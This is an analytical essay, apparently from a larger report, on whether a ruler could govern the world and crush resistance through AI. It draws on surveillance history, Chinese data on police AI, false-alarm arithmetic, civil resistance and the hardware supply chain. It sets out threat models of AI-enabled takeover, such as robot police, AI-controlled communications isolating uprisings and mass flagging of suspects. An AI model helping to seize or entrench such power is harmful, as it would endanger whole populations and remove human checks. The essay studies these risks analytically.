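Some knowledge never reaches a computer, however powerful it is. A farmer who distrusts the government doesn't report his second well. A baker may not know whether she would switch from wheat to rye until the price of wheat doubles and she has to decide. Commuters may tell a survey that they would pay more for a faster train, then keep taking the slow one.

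AI could narrow each of these gaps. It might infer that the well exists from seeing a green field in a dry month, or offer the baker different prices to see what she does. But such an experiment reveals what people want only if they are free to refuse and bear the consequences of choosing badly. A planner who ran enough of these experiments would have largely recreated a market.

A world ruler could also leave existing markets alone. Britain taxed India and Germany taxed occupied France without trying to plan either economy in full. A ruler can stay in power without knowing how many shoes people need, so Hayek's argument is a much stronger objection to planning the world's economy than to controlling the world.

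Markets are risky for a dictator because they let people build up money, warehouses and business contacts that he doesn't control. If he suppressed markets for that reason, he would lose the information prices provide, just when he had more decisions to make that required it.

### Simplifying society in order to govern it

Governments have often changed how their subjects live in order to understand them more easily. James Scott, a political scientist and anthropologist, called this making society "legible" in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Distant officials could not make sense of thousands of local customs about names, land and measures, so they imposed fixed surnames, standard units and land registers. These let them tax and conscript people they had never met.

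Legibility is often useful, and a modern pension system could hardly work without it. It does damage when a government mistakes its simplified record for the whole truth and remakes the world to match it. German foresters, for example, replaced mixed woodland with rows of spruce, which were easy to count and value. Their accounts had left out the undergrowth, insects and rich soil that kept the old forests healthy. The first crop of spruce did well, but later ones grew poorly because the new forests lacked these things.

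Tanzania's government made a similar mistake with people in the 1970s. It moved millions of farmers into planned villages so that it could provide services and modernise agriculture. Many ended up far from the fields whose soil and rainfall they understood, and food production suffered.

Scott thought the worst disasters needed four things together: simplified records, great confidence in scientific planning, a state willing to use force, and a population too weak to stop it. A world ruler with a very capable AI could easily have all four.

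AI might make the first of these unnecessary. Land registers had only a few columns because clerks could handle only a few, whereas an AI could track a different arrangement for every village, described in the villagers' own words. That would remove one common reason for forcing people into standard forms, but it wouldn't protect them from a planner who was confident and wrong. The foresters didn't know which facts they were leaving out, and a more detailed record would have helped only if it happened to include those facts.

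### Frightened people make poor informants

The more people fear a ruler, the less he can learn about what they think. Political scientists call this the dictator's dilemma. On 21 December 1989, the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu called a mass rally in Bucharest to show how much support he had. Part of the crowd started to jeer, and he fled the city by helicopter the next day.

Training an AI on what people write may not help if they live under repression. Yang argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that people change their behaviour under repression in ways that leave less useful information in the data, so more repression makes the AI worse at helping an autocrat stay in control. He calls this the "authoritarian data problem".

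Suppose half the population opposes the ruler, all his supporters praise him online, and fear makes 95 per cent of his opponents do the same. An AI that reads a post praising him can lower its estimate that the writer is an opponent only from 50 per cent to about 49 per cent. More posts from the same people add little, because an opponent who praises him once out of fear will usually do it again. This fits Yang's claim in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that better algorithms, more computing power and more data are not enough to solve the problem.

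Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) praises Yang for testing specific hypotheses against quantitative data, when earlier writers had made only sweeping claims. The writer had made a similar argument himself.

Autocracies currently have one way around the problem. According to the summary of Yang's article "The Authoritarian Data Problem" on Journal of Democracy's *Eddie Yang* page, they can collect valuable data from democracies, where people speak more freely. A world ruler would lose that source because there would be no free countries left. He could still use data from before the conquest, but he would learn less and less from it about people who had grown up under his rule.

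An AI could also learn from what people buy, where they go and whom they meet, which are harder to disguise than opinions. People might even confide in it. Many already tell chatbots things they would not tell a neighbour, though they would probably stop once someone was arrested for what they had told one.

For everyday government, the more serious loss may be reports of ordinary problems. If a town's water is making people ill and the official in charge punishes those who complain, the central government may not hear of it until the hospital is full. An autocrat can reduce this problem by letting people criticise local services while forbidding them to criticise him. China does something like this with its telephone hotlines for complaints about local government. This works less well when people need to complain about the autocrat's own policy.

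### AI ministers and AI lawmaking

In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the title of minister to Diella, a chatbot that had been helping people use the government's website. Rama put Diella in charge of public procurement, where corruption is a persistent problem, and promised tenders "100%" free of it. But he also said the government was not delegating final decisions or the responsibility for governing, according to El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* (2026).

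A year later, Diella was hardly doing even the preparatory work. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) reports that the head of the procurement agency said the project was still in development and its technical specifications had only just been finished. Charter97 (2026) cites a more favourable analysis from December 2025, in which experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations said Diella had made procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. It is hard to see how Diella could have done this before its specifications were finished.

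The economy minister has since said that AI will enter procurement in the autumn, but reports differ on the year. The headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026) suggests 2026, while *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, from the government's media agency MIA, gives 2027.

Diella does seem to have become more useful as an assistant. In Tv Klan's *Kryeministri Rama*, an Albanian official says it can now provide 19 online services in response to a single voice command. That may save an elderly person a trip to an office, but running a ministry would require far more.

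IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors have accused senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes. ABC Color found no sign that anyone had used Diella itself for this. The avatar had told parliament that it had no relatives to favour or friends to reward, but the people who run it do, and they can be corrupt even if the AI itself is incorruptible.

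Albania's Constitutional Court rejected a challenge over Diella from 39 opposition members of parliament in October 2026, and published its reasons in November. 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026) reports that the court saw Diella as a tool for processing data, with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. The judges reasoned that a technological tool cannot create, transfer or replace public authority, so the official who holds the authority remains responsible for what the tool does. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that they also wanted a way to suspend such a system if someone might have manipulated its data. But ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* notes that the court did not decide whether the appointment was constitutional.

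The ruling settles who is legally responsible, which may differ from who decides in practice, as it did with the Ming emperors and their drafters.

The United Arab Emirates has announced more ambitious plans. In April 2025 its cabinet approved an office that would use AI to help draft laws and track their effects, which the government expected to speed up lawmaking by up to 70 per cent. Two months later, the ruler of Dubai announced that an AI system would join the cabinet as an advisory member in January 2026. The 70 per cent figure is a forecast, and people would still approve the laws under both plans. The Emirates may be a better guide than Albania to what a dictator could do, since its rulers face no elections and could choose to delegate much more.

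### One error repeated across a country

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how automation can fail even when the software does what its designers intended. From the mid-2010s until 2019, the government used it to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. The software was less advanced than current AI, and the error was in the arithmetic officials chose.

People on benefits had to report their income every fortnight, but the tax office had only a yearly total. The system often divided that total by 26 and used the result as the person's income for every fortnight. For example, a student might have earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her yearly income was $26,000, so the system calculated that she had earned $1,000 every fortnight, including those when she was on benefits. It treated that $1,000 as income she had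 failed to report, and the government told her to pay money back. She had to find old payslips to prove that she owed nothing.

A clerk who made this mistake would have harmed only the people whose files he handled, but the automated scheme harmed hundreds of thousands of people before the government dropped the method and agreed to repay them. A royal commission later condemned the scheme and found that government lawyers had raised doubts about its legality before it began.

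Several outside institutions helped to stop it. Welfare recipients complained, journalists published their stories, legal aid lawyers took cases to court, and the opposition asked questions in parliament. Correction still took years. A world ruler would have to tolerate critics like these, whom most dictators dislike, or find some other way to learn about such errors.

A better AI would probably have spotted the problem with the averaging, since anyone who thinks about seasonal work can see it. But the lawyers had spotted a problem too, and the scheme went ahead anyway. An AI that obeys its ruler might do no more than they did. Copies of one model might also all miss the same error, so having one copy check another's work may help less than it appears to.

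### How reliable AI would have to be

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025. By May 2026 METR had estimated it at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, though it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above that.

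Progress has been very fast, but a government that got every second case wrong would be useless. At 80 per cent success, the time horizons are much shorter, often a fifth as long or less. METR fits a curve to each model's results, and one can extend it to higher success rates. If *H* is the 50 per cent horizon, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^β),

where β depends on how quickly performance falls as tasks get longer. If the 80 per cent horizon is a fifth of *H*, then β is about 0.86. A model with a 16-hour horizon at 50 per cent would manage about three hours at 80 per cent, less than five minutes at 99 per cent, and about a second at 99.99 per cent.

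The last of these figures shouldn't be taken literally, because METR's data provide little evidence about such high success rates, and AI makes almost no errors on many tasks that take a person longer than a second. Ordinary software already calculates routine pension payments, so they don't need a language model. The ruler could also have several systems work on the same case and compare their answers. The curve is a better guide to long, unusual cases, such as a disputed inheritance or a failing hospital, where one bad early judgement can spoil all the later work.

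METR's tasks, which are mostly in software and research, also tend to be simpler than a government's because they have a clear goal and nobody is trying to deceive the model. Tax inspectors deal with people who hide receipts, and building inspectors deal with people who offer bribes, so a high score on METR's tasks is only weak evidence that AI could do either job.

If time horizons kept doubling every four months, which is close to some recent estimates, and the curve kept its shape, the 99 per cent horizon would grow from under five minutes to a working week in about three years. An actor that took over before then would need many people to find and correct the AI's mistakes, and those people would have to feel safe reporting them.

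## Could AI find and suppress resistance?

People have resisted unwanted rulers in at least five ways, each of which deprives the ruler of something different. Evasion, such as hiding income or ignoring an order when nobody is looking, denies the ruler revenue and accurate information. Strikes withhold labour. Mass protests show that not everyone accepts the regime, and soldiers and officials who see them may reconsider their loyalty. Sabotage damages equipment, and armed revolts seize territory that the ruler must then retake.

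Some forms of resistance need far more people than others. Protests and revolts depend on thousands of people trusting one another, so a ruler can stop many of them by finding a few organisers early. Sabotage is harder to stop because one person can wreck a machine, so a ruler would have to catch nearly everyone who tried it.

80,000 Hours, in an article on stable totalitarianism (a totalitarian regime that lasts for thousands of years or even for ever), says internal resistance helped bring down past totalitarian regimes and argues that AI might eliminate such resistance. New technology might also help resisters, for instance by making it easier to share information. 80,000 Hours very roughly estimates the risk of stable totalitarianism over the next century at below 1 per cent, partly because it expects the rest of the world to fight any attempt, which is reassuring only if resistance can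 still succeed.

### How the Stasi watched East Germany

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, ran one of the densest surveillance networks in history. By 1988 it had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 informers, according to BStU, the agency that kept its files after German reunification. The number of informers is an uncertain estimate, and DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reports that the previous one was 174,000. East Germany had about 16 million inhabitants, so watching the whole world at that density would take about 47 million employees and 97 million informers.

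Some of these people did not spy on anyone. The historian Gary Bruce studied two of the Stasi's district offices for a chapter of *The Stasi at Home and Abroad* (Spiekermann, 2014). In one, Perleberg, only 24 of the 53 employees watched the population, and most of the others were clerks and guards. Across the country, nearly two-fifths of the informers either lent the Stasi their homes for secret meetings or were local officials who reported only in general terms. These officials heard little of interest because their neighbours usually knew they supported the regime.

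The Perleberg officers held 2,787 meetings with informers in 1987 and received more than 5,000 reports, or about 200 for each officer. The Stasi promoted officers who held many meetings, which encouraged them to recruit whoever was easiest to get. About half of all informers belonged to the ruling party, but the Stasi's leaders objected to recruiting party members. Officers forced others to inform by threatening to expose something in their past, although the minister, Erich Mielke, had complained that coerced informers damaged the organisation.

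A lot of the information was worthless. In the late 1950s a 70-year-old man told the Stasi that his cleaning lady was a Western spy. After investigating for a year, the officers concluded that he was taking revenge because she had refused to sleep with him.

AI could remove the shortage of people to listen and read. If everyone on Earth speaks about 16,000 words a day, a language model reading transcripts of all of it would process about 175 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. At an illustrative price of 10 cents per million tokens, that would cost about $6 billion a year, a trivial sum for a world government. Recording and transcribing the speech would be much harder than reading it.

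But the Stasi failed despite knowing a great deal. After an uprising took it by surprise in June 1953, it doubled its informers within two years, and East Germany saw no comparable revolt for more than three decades. The Berlin Wall probably also helped prevent one, since it left people with no easy way out. In October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig while armed units stood ready, and nobody gave the order to shoot. By December, citizens were occupying Stasi offices, and in January they stormed its headquarters. The regime could have named many of the marchers, but it wasn't confident that its own forces would fire on them or that Soviet troops would help if they didn't. A ruler with robot police would have been less likely to hesitate.

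The Stasi's surveillance did damage that outlasted the regime. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) compared neighbouring counties on either side of district borders, because the Stasi's district administrations had recruited informers at different rates. In places with one standard deviation more informers (a difference of more than a third of the average), people still trusted strangers less after reunification and earned about €84 a month less. An ordinary dictator would eventually lose tax revenue as a result, but a ruler whose income came from machines might not care.

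### How much of China's surveillance depends on people

China has far better technology than East Germany had, but the political scientist Minxin Pei argues in *The Sentinel State* (2024) that its surveillance still rests mainly on people and organisation. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), he estimates that 0.7 to 1.1 per cent of the population, or 9.8 to 15.4 million people, are ordinary informers, not counting the specialised informers whom the police recruit. WBUR (2024) gives a figure of 16 million, slightly above Pei's range, and reports that spending on domestic security rose twenty-fourfold between 1991 and 2020.

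China has few secret police for its population. According to The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024), the main domestic security agency probably has about 100,000 agents. It would have 8.4 million if China had as many agents per person as the Stasi did. China manages with so few because the Communist Party can give the work to universities, neighbourhood committees and state-owned companies, and because most informers are unpaid.

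Pei argues partly that machines can't do some surveillance jobs, such as checking in person that someone on a watch list is where he is supposed to be. Before politically sensitive dates, local authorities may assign a team of five to a single important target. They couldn't do that for everyone, since Pei estimates that two mass surveillance programmes list between 7.3 and 12.7 million people, and five watchers for each would require at least 36 million. He thinks the system could become overwhelmed if an economic slump drove another 1 per cent of the population into protest or other activity against the government.

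His evidence comes mostly from the yearbooks that China's nearly 3,000 counties publish about their own work. They include details the central government would keep secret, but probably more about meetings and informers than about software. Pei says that outsiders know little about how the high-tech part works, so he could be underestimating it. Much of the labour he describes is office work, such as coordinating agencies, which a later AI might take over, though the visits would still need a person or a robot.

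Pei finds that other autocracies can import Chinese cameras but not a party that reaches into every workplace and block of flats. This may be Pei's most discouraging finding for an actor trying to rule the world, because a conqueror would have the same problem in almost every country it took. It could put up cameras within months, but it would have to recruit informers from people who had just lost a war to it.

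### Searching for known opponents and guessing at unknown ones

AI surveillance has two quite different uses, which recent cases from Moscow and Xinjiang illustrate. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares these and four other systems, using published investigations, contracts and official statements.

Moscow introduced a facial-recognition system called Sfera as a convenient way to pay on the metro. By 2022, police had used it to detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. They also arrested past protesters shortly before major holidays, when nobody had planned a demonstration. The police already knew whom they wanted and used the system to find them.

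Xinjiang, in north-west China, is home to most of the country's Uyghurs, a mainly Muslim people. Police there use a platform that combines people's biometric and medical records, utility data, locations and private communications. Officials can also record that someone has donated to a mosque or preached without permission. Unlike the Moscow police, the Xinjiang police use their platform to find people they don't yet suspect. Sania and colleagues report that the data collection is advanced, but that officials use simple rules, not machine-learning predictions, to decide whom to detain. Some of the supposed signs of criminality are absurd, such as changes in facial expression or skin pores.

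In one week, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious, according to a Chinese government bulletin from June 2017 that journalists obtained and published two years later. Officials sent 15,683 of them to what they called education and training, and put another 706 in criminal detention. The United Nations human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions in Xinjiang may amount to crimes against humanity.

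No large revolt followed, so crude software was enough for a government willing to detain people on such weak grounds. But Xinjiang has under 2 per cent of China's population, and Beijing could bring in money and police from the rest of the country. A world ruler that treated every region this way would have nowhere else to get them.

### Whether police AI reduces protest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best quantitative evidence. It identifies purchases of facial-recognition technology by the police and other security agencies among almost 3 million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019. It also uses 9,267 episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database of events extracted from news reports. These include protests, public demands and threats such as calls for a boycott.

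Local governments reacted to unrest by buying more of the technology. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

It is harder to find out whether the purchases worked, because the police buy most where they expect trouble. A city full of cameras might still have many protests even if the cameras had halved the number. Beraja and colleagues dealt with this problem by using the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest but which the police can't control. They predicted each prefecture's unrest from its local weather and from whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. Then they checked whether the same conditions led to less unrest where the police had already bought more AI.

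Where the police had more AI, actual unrest rose less for the same rise in predicted unrest. With an average amount of police AI, a rise of one standard deviation in predicted unrest went with a rise of 0.92 in actual unrest. With one standard deviation more AI, the rise was 0.69, about a quarter less. Where the police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the reduction was about half. Cameras alone had no such effect, and neither did facial-recognition AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies. This makes it less likely that places with more police AI had less unrest simply because they were better governed.

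The size of the effect is uncertain. A rough 95 per cent interval for the basic estimate runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. The purchases, unlike the weather, were not random, so some other difference between the prefectures could explain part of the result. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

Even at face value, the result shows that AI reduced unrest without ending it. If the effect kept growing linearly, a prefecture would need about four standard deviations more AI than average to cancel the influence of the weather completely, and few places in the data come close to that. The technology was also much weaker than today's. The study measured facial recognition software, and an AI that could read messages and question suspects might do far more. Nobody seems to have measured the effect of such systems on protest.

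The results also bear on Pei's claim about labour. A year after police departments bought facial-recognition AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the new officers worked at desks instead of on patrol. So AI does seem to replace some police work, though this was in a system that still had millions of informers.

### Eighty-two million false alarms

An AI searching a very large population for a few unknown opponents could end up flagging mostly innocent people, and better cameras don't solve this problem. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 resists the ruler, which is 820,000 people in a world of 8.2 billion. If an AI detector caught 99 per cent of them and wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of everyone else, it would flag about 812,000 resisters and 82 million other people. About 99 in every 100 people it flagged would not be resisters.

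More generally, if a share *r* of the population resists, the detector catches a share *s* of them, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, then the share of flagged people who really resist is

*rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

When resisters are rare, this depends mostly on the false alarm rate.

| False alarm rate | Resisters flagged | Others flagged | Share of flagged who resist |
|---|---|---|---|
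| 1 in 100 | 812,000 | 82 million | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 812,000 | 8.2 million | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 812,000 | 820,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 812,000 | 82,000 | 91% |

A detector with 1 false alarm in 100,000 would be extremely accurate, but the table counts only one judgement per person. If the detector judged everyone afresh every day, with independent errors, the same rate would produce false alarms about some 30 million people in a year. The errors would probably not be independent, because whatever made an innocent person look suspicious on Monday would still be there on Tuesday. Fewer people would then be falsely flagged, but the same people would come under suspicion repeatedly.

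It would also be hard to find out how accurate the detector was. Engineers can test and improve face recognition software by checking whether two photographs show the same person, but nobody can look up whether a woman who has done nothing yet will join a revolt next year. The ruler might use confessions instead, but people confess falsely when the police frighten them enough, and those confessions would make the AI's wrong accusations look correct. Yang found that fear already makes people's public statements less informative, and false confessions would make the evidence even less reliable.

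A second check would help a lot if it drew on new information. If another detector of the same accuracy made independent mistakes, it would cut the 82 million false alarms to about 820,000 and still catch about 804,000 resisters. A very capable AI could look carefully at each case, which no secret police has ever been able to do. A second copy of the same model looking at the same records would add little.

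Human checks can also become a formality. The Israeli military has used an AI system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza, reportedly with an error rate of about 10 per cent. The military says its analysts verify each target against its rules and international law. According to investigative reports that Sania and colleagues cite, analysts spent as little as 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. A ruler with 82 million alarms to check would be under even more pressure to hurry.

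Amsterdam abandoned its software for finding welfare fraud after a series of audits. The software was more likely to wrongly flag people who weren't Dutch. A city council has to answer to the people it wrongly accuses, or at least to their neighbours, but a dictator may be satisfied with a detector that makes many mistakes, as long as it frightens people.

### What happens when a ruler punishes the innocent

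A ruler could investigate everyone the detector flagged, ignore the weaker cases, or punish everyone it flagged. Investigating 82 million people with a team of five for each would take more than 400 million watchers. Ignoring the weaker cases would let more resisters go free. Punishing everyone takes the least thought, and rulers have often done it.

The usual objection is that this creates new opponents. If 1 in 100 of the 82 million wrongly punished people began to resist, the ruler would gain 820,000 new enemies, about as many as it had at the start, and the relatives and friends of those punished might resist too. At 1 false alarm in 100,000, the same rate of resistance among the wrongly punished would create only about 820. Besides saving work, a more accurate detector might therefore let a ruler repress people for decades without provoking the rest of the population.

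Fear of punishment also works only if obedience makes people safer. If the false alarm rate were 1 per cent everywhere, obedience would still make people safer, because a resister would be 99 times as likely as anyone else to be punished. But false alarms tend to fall on particular groups. If a third of the young men in one district went to prison whatever they did, the others would have less to lose by joining the resistance and more reason to want revenge.

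Evidence from real wars is mixed on whether bombardment suppresses resistance. The economists Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubín studied American bombing in Vietnam, where an early computer program scored the security of each hamlet and rounded the result. They compared hamlets just above and just below the rounding thresholds, which were alike except that one group was bombed more, and found that bombing increased the communists' military and political activity. Jason Lyall, co-author of the study of mechanised armies, found the opposite in Chechnya. Russian artillery there shelled villages more or less at random, and insurgent attacks fell by about a quarter in the shelled villages relative to similar villages that weren't shelled.

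One explanation, from the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas, is that indiscriminate violence backfires mainly when a rival can protect the victims. In Vietnam, a villager who had lost his home could join a large and well-supplied communist army. The Chechen insurgents were much weaker by then, and Xinjiang had no rebel army at all. If Kalyvas is right, cruelty would be safer for a ruler that already dominated the world, because no rival would be left to protect the victims. It would be riskier for one still fighting for the last few regions.

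### How many people a protest needs

Public protest has often worked against well-armed governments. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. The mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time, and the violent ones 26 per cent.

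Chenoweth and Stephan think nonviolent campaigns did better than violent ones mostly because they were larger. Old people, parents and cautious people can join a march or a boycott but will rarely join a guerrilla band. A large, varied crowd is more likely to include people the soldiers know, which makes the soldiers less willing to shoot. Part of the difference may arise because people probably choose peaceful methods more often where the regime is already weak. Many campaigns counted as nonviolent also had some rioting at the edges.

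Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign in the data had failed when at least 3.5 per cent of the population took part at its peak. Chenoweth has since identified two exceptions, in Brunei in 1962 and in Bahrain in 2011. For the whole world, 3.5 per cent would be 287 million people. The figure only describes past cases, though activists have often treated it as a rule. Few campaigns had reached 3.5 per cent, and many regimes fell to much smaller crowds.

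Bahrain may be the closest thing to a test of police with no ties to the crowd. A very large share of its citizens, most of them Shia Muslims, joined the protests against a Sunni monarchy. The government had recruited many of its police from Sunni communities abroad, and Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states sent troops to help. Hardly any of these men had relatives among the protesters, and the monarchy survived. Robots would have even less in common with a crowd, although an AI with firm principles might refuse to fire, as some soldiers have.

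Nonviolent campaigns have become less successful almost everywhere. By Chenoweth's count, about two-thirds succeeded in the 1990s and only about a third in the 2010s. AI can't explain much of this, since few governments had useful facial recognition when the decline began. Chenoweth points to smaller crowds, to governments that have learned from one another, and to movements that rely on marches organised online and make too little use of strikes. Violent campaigns did even worse in the 2010s, with a success rate below 10 per cent.

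Each of these campaigns took place in a single country, and outsiders often gave money, publicity or a place to flee to. A campaign against a world ruler would have no outsiders to help it. It might also have to begin in many places at once, because a ruler with nothing to fear elsewhere could send its reserves to the first city that rose up. An AI that controlled communications would have a good chance of keeping other cities from hearing about the uprising in time to join it.

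### Strikes and sabotage when machines do the work

A strike loses its force when the ruler no longer needs the strikers, and that may happen quite suddenly. Suppose people do only 5 per cent of the work in an economy and machines do the rest. A general strike would cut output by 5 per cent if the machines could carry on alone, but it would soon stop nearly all production if only the strikers could repair them. Automation could therefore give the last essential workers more power than workers have ever had, until machines could do their jobs too.

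If robots do the policing, there may be only a few hundred people whose defection would matter, such as the engineers who can change the robots' instructions. They would have great power if they acted together, but a ruler could watch so few people extremely closely.

Sabotage might become more effective than either. A society that runs on machines depends on power lines, data centres and factories, some of which are hard to guard and slow to replace. If a detector caught 99 per cent of the 820,000 resisters, about 8,200 would remain at large, or 1 for every million people. They would be too few for a mass protest, but they could still do a lot of damage as saboteurs.

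But damage alone doesn't overthrow a government. In the South African War of 1899 to 1902, Boer guerrillas kept attacking the railways that supplied the British army. Britain built about 8,000 small forts along the railways and elsewhere, and manned them with at least 50,000 soldiers. It also burned farms and put civilians into camps, where tens of thousands died, most of them children. The guerrillas tied down an army many times their size but still surrendered. Sabotage would also cut off electricity and water for ordinary people, some of whom would blame the saboteurs.

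The most dangerous saboteurs would be the technicians who already have access to the machines. False alarms are a much smaller problem in this group because there are fewer people to check. If the ruler still depended on 1 million technicians, a detector with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent would wrongly flag about 10,000 of them, and the ruler could investigate each one thoroughly. But if it locked them up during the investigation, it would lose 10,000 of the people who kept its machines running, and the other 990,000 would have a reason to try to escape.

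## What would have to be supplied to the machines and to the people?

If every technician stopped work, today's AI systems would fail at different times. A data centre, a building full of the computers that run AI, might last a few days after losing its electricity supply but could go for years without new chips. Anyone ruling through AI would have to maintain the supply of both. A ruler who wanted to keep people alive would also have to ensure that 8.2 billion of them had food, water, fuel and medicine.

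### What the machines need

The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's total, and expected their use to grow by about 15 per cent a year. At that rate they would use about 550 terawatt-hours in 2026, an average of 63 gigawatts, which is roughly the output of 65 large nuclear reactors. AI accounts for only part of this use.

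A robot police force would need electricity too. If each robot used half a kilowatt around the clock, a force of 33 million would draw about 16 gigawatts, and one of 328 million about 164 gigawatts. The world generates about 3,600 gigawatts on average, so a ruler could find enough by cutting off other users. Delivering the electricity without interruption and maintaining the machines' other supplies would be harder. The times in this table are rough and vary from site to site.

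| Supply | How soon its loss would stop the machines | People who keep it going |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Minutes on batteries, then a day to several days on generators | Grid operators, line workers, power-station engineers |
| Cooling | Minutes | Pipefitters, refrigeration technicians |
| Networks | Immediately for robots that need remote control | Fibre technicians, crews of cable ships |
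| Spare parts | Weeks to years | Data-centre technicians, drivers, warehouse workers |
| New chips | Years | Chip-factory engineers, equipment specialists, miners |

Some of these trades are small. Undersea cables carry nearly all the data that crosses oceans, and anchors, fishing gear and other hazards damage them 150 to 200 times a year. A few dozen specialised ships repair them. Large transformers, which change the voltage between power lines and their users, can take two to four years to arrive after they are ordered.

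Chip production is the most concentrated part of the chain. Nvidia designs most AI chips and sells several million a year, but TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, along with about 90 per cent of all the world's most advanced chips. TSMC prints the finest patterns with extreme-ultraviolet machines. Only ASML in the Netherlands can build these machines, and it delivers a few dozen a year. Each has about 100,000 parts, including mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, two German firms with no real competitors for these parts.

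An industry can keep working even after it loses its main source of a material. Chipmakers' suppliers melt silicon in crucibles of very pure quartz, most of which comes from mines around one small town, Spruce Pine in North Carolina. Hurricane Helene stopped the mines in September 2024, but the industry had enough quartz in stock to keep going. Ukraine produced about half of the neon that chipmakers used in their lasers until the Russian invasion of 2022 closed its main plants. Chipmakers then used their stocks, recycled more gas and found other suppliers. But skilled people in countries at peace did most of this adapting, and a ruler who had just fought a world war might have trouble finding enough of them.

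### How long the chips would last

If 9 per cent of an AI workforce's remaining chips fail each year and nobody replaces them, a share of 0.91^*t* is left after *t* years. Half are gone after ln 0.5 / ln 0.91, or about 7.3 years.

Tom's Hardware calculated the 9 per cent figure from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model. Meta ran 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 54 days and recorded 419 unplanned interruptions. Faulty chips caused 148 of these and the chips' memory caused 72. Those 220 interruptions equal 1.3 per cent of the number of chips in 54 days, or about 9 per cent in a year. Data Center Dynamics lists another 36 interruptions from other parts of the chips, which would raise the yearly rate to nearly 11 per cent.

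But these are interruptions to a training run, and a chip that recovered after a restart counts the same as one that burned out. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* gives a higher rate of one failure per chip every 50,000 hours, or about 17 failures a year for every 100 chips. Dividing Meta's total running time by all 419 interruptions gives almost the same rate, so Epoch's estimate seems to include faults unrelated to the chips, such as the 54 software bugs in Lockwood's breakdown of Meta's figures.

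A longer record suggests that chips fail more slowly. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses 19,319 GPUs, the type of chip most AI runs on, from an American supercomputer called Titan. Of these, 1,127 first failed by losing their connection to the rest of the computer and 3,093 by having a serious memory error, which together make up 22 per cent. *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (2025) says the records cover more than six years, so about 4 per cent failed each year. This rate is rough, because some chips may not have been in use for the whole period and an older batch failed much more often than a newer one.

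Whole systems break down more often than the chips inside them. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month in its AI clusters, and that the vendor had to repair many of the faults. A server often holds eight chips, and a broken power supply or cable can disable all eight.

| Loss with no repair or replacement | Half gone after | Nine-tenths gone after |
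|---|---|---|
| 4 per cent a year | 17 years | 56 years |
| 9 per cent a year | 7 years | 24 years |
| 2 per cent a month | 3 years | 9 years |
| 5 per cent a month | 1 year | 4 years |

In the first few years, an AI workforce would depend more on repair crews than on chip factories. With good repairs, it might keep most of its chips for a decade, but without them it could lose half its capacity in one to three years. Even with repairs, it would need spares. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), which studied two and a half years of errors on a large American system called Delta, projects that bigger systems would need 5 to 20 per cent more machines than the work requires.

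All the rows assume a constant failure rate, although old equipment usually fails more often. The evidence on ageing is poor because large AI data centres are so new. Tom's Hardware reported that an unnamed Google architect expected chips to last one to three years under heavy use. But Goedecke notes that Google says some of its own AI chips still run at full load after eight years. Goedecke also cites the head of Amazon's cloud business, who said in February 2026 that the business had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. Google and Amazon both benefit if investors believe chips last a long time.

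Chips usually become unprofitable before they break. Fortune (2026) reports an estimate that AI hardware loses its economic value in about three years. By this estimate, an H100 earned $36,000 in its second year but lost more than $4,400 in its fourth. A ruler without competitors could ignore such losses and keep using old chips for as long as they worked.

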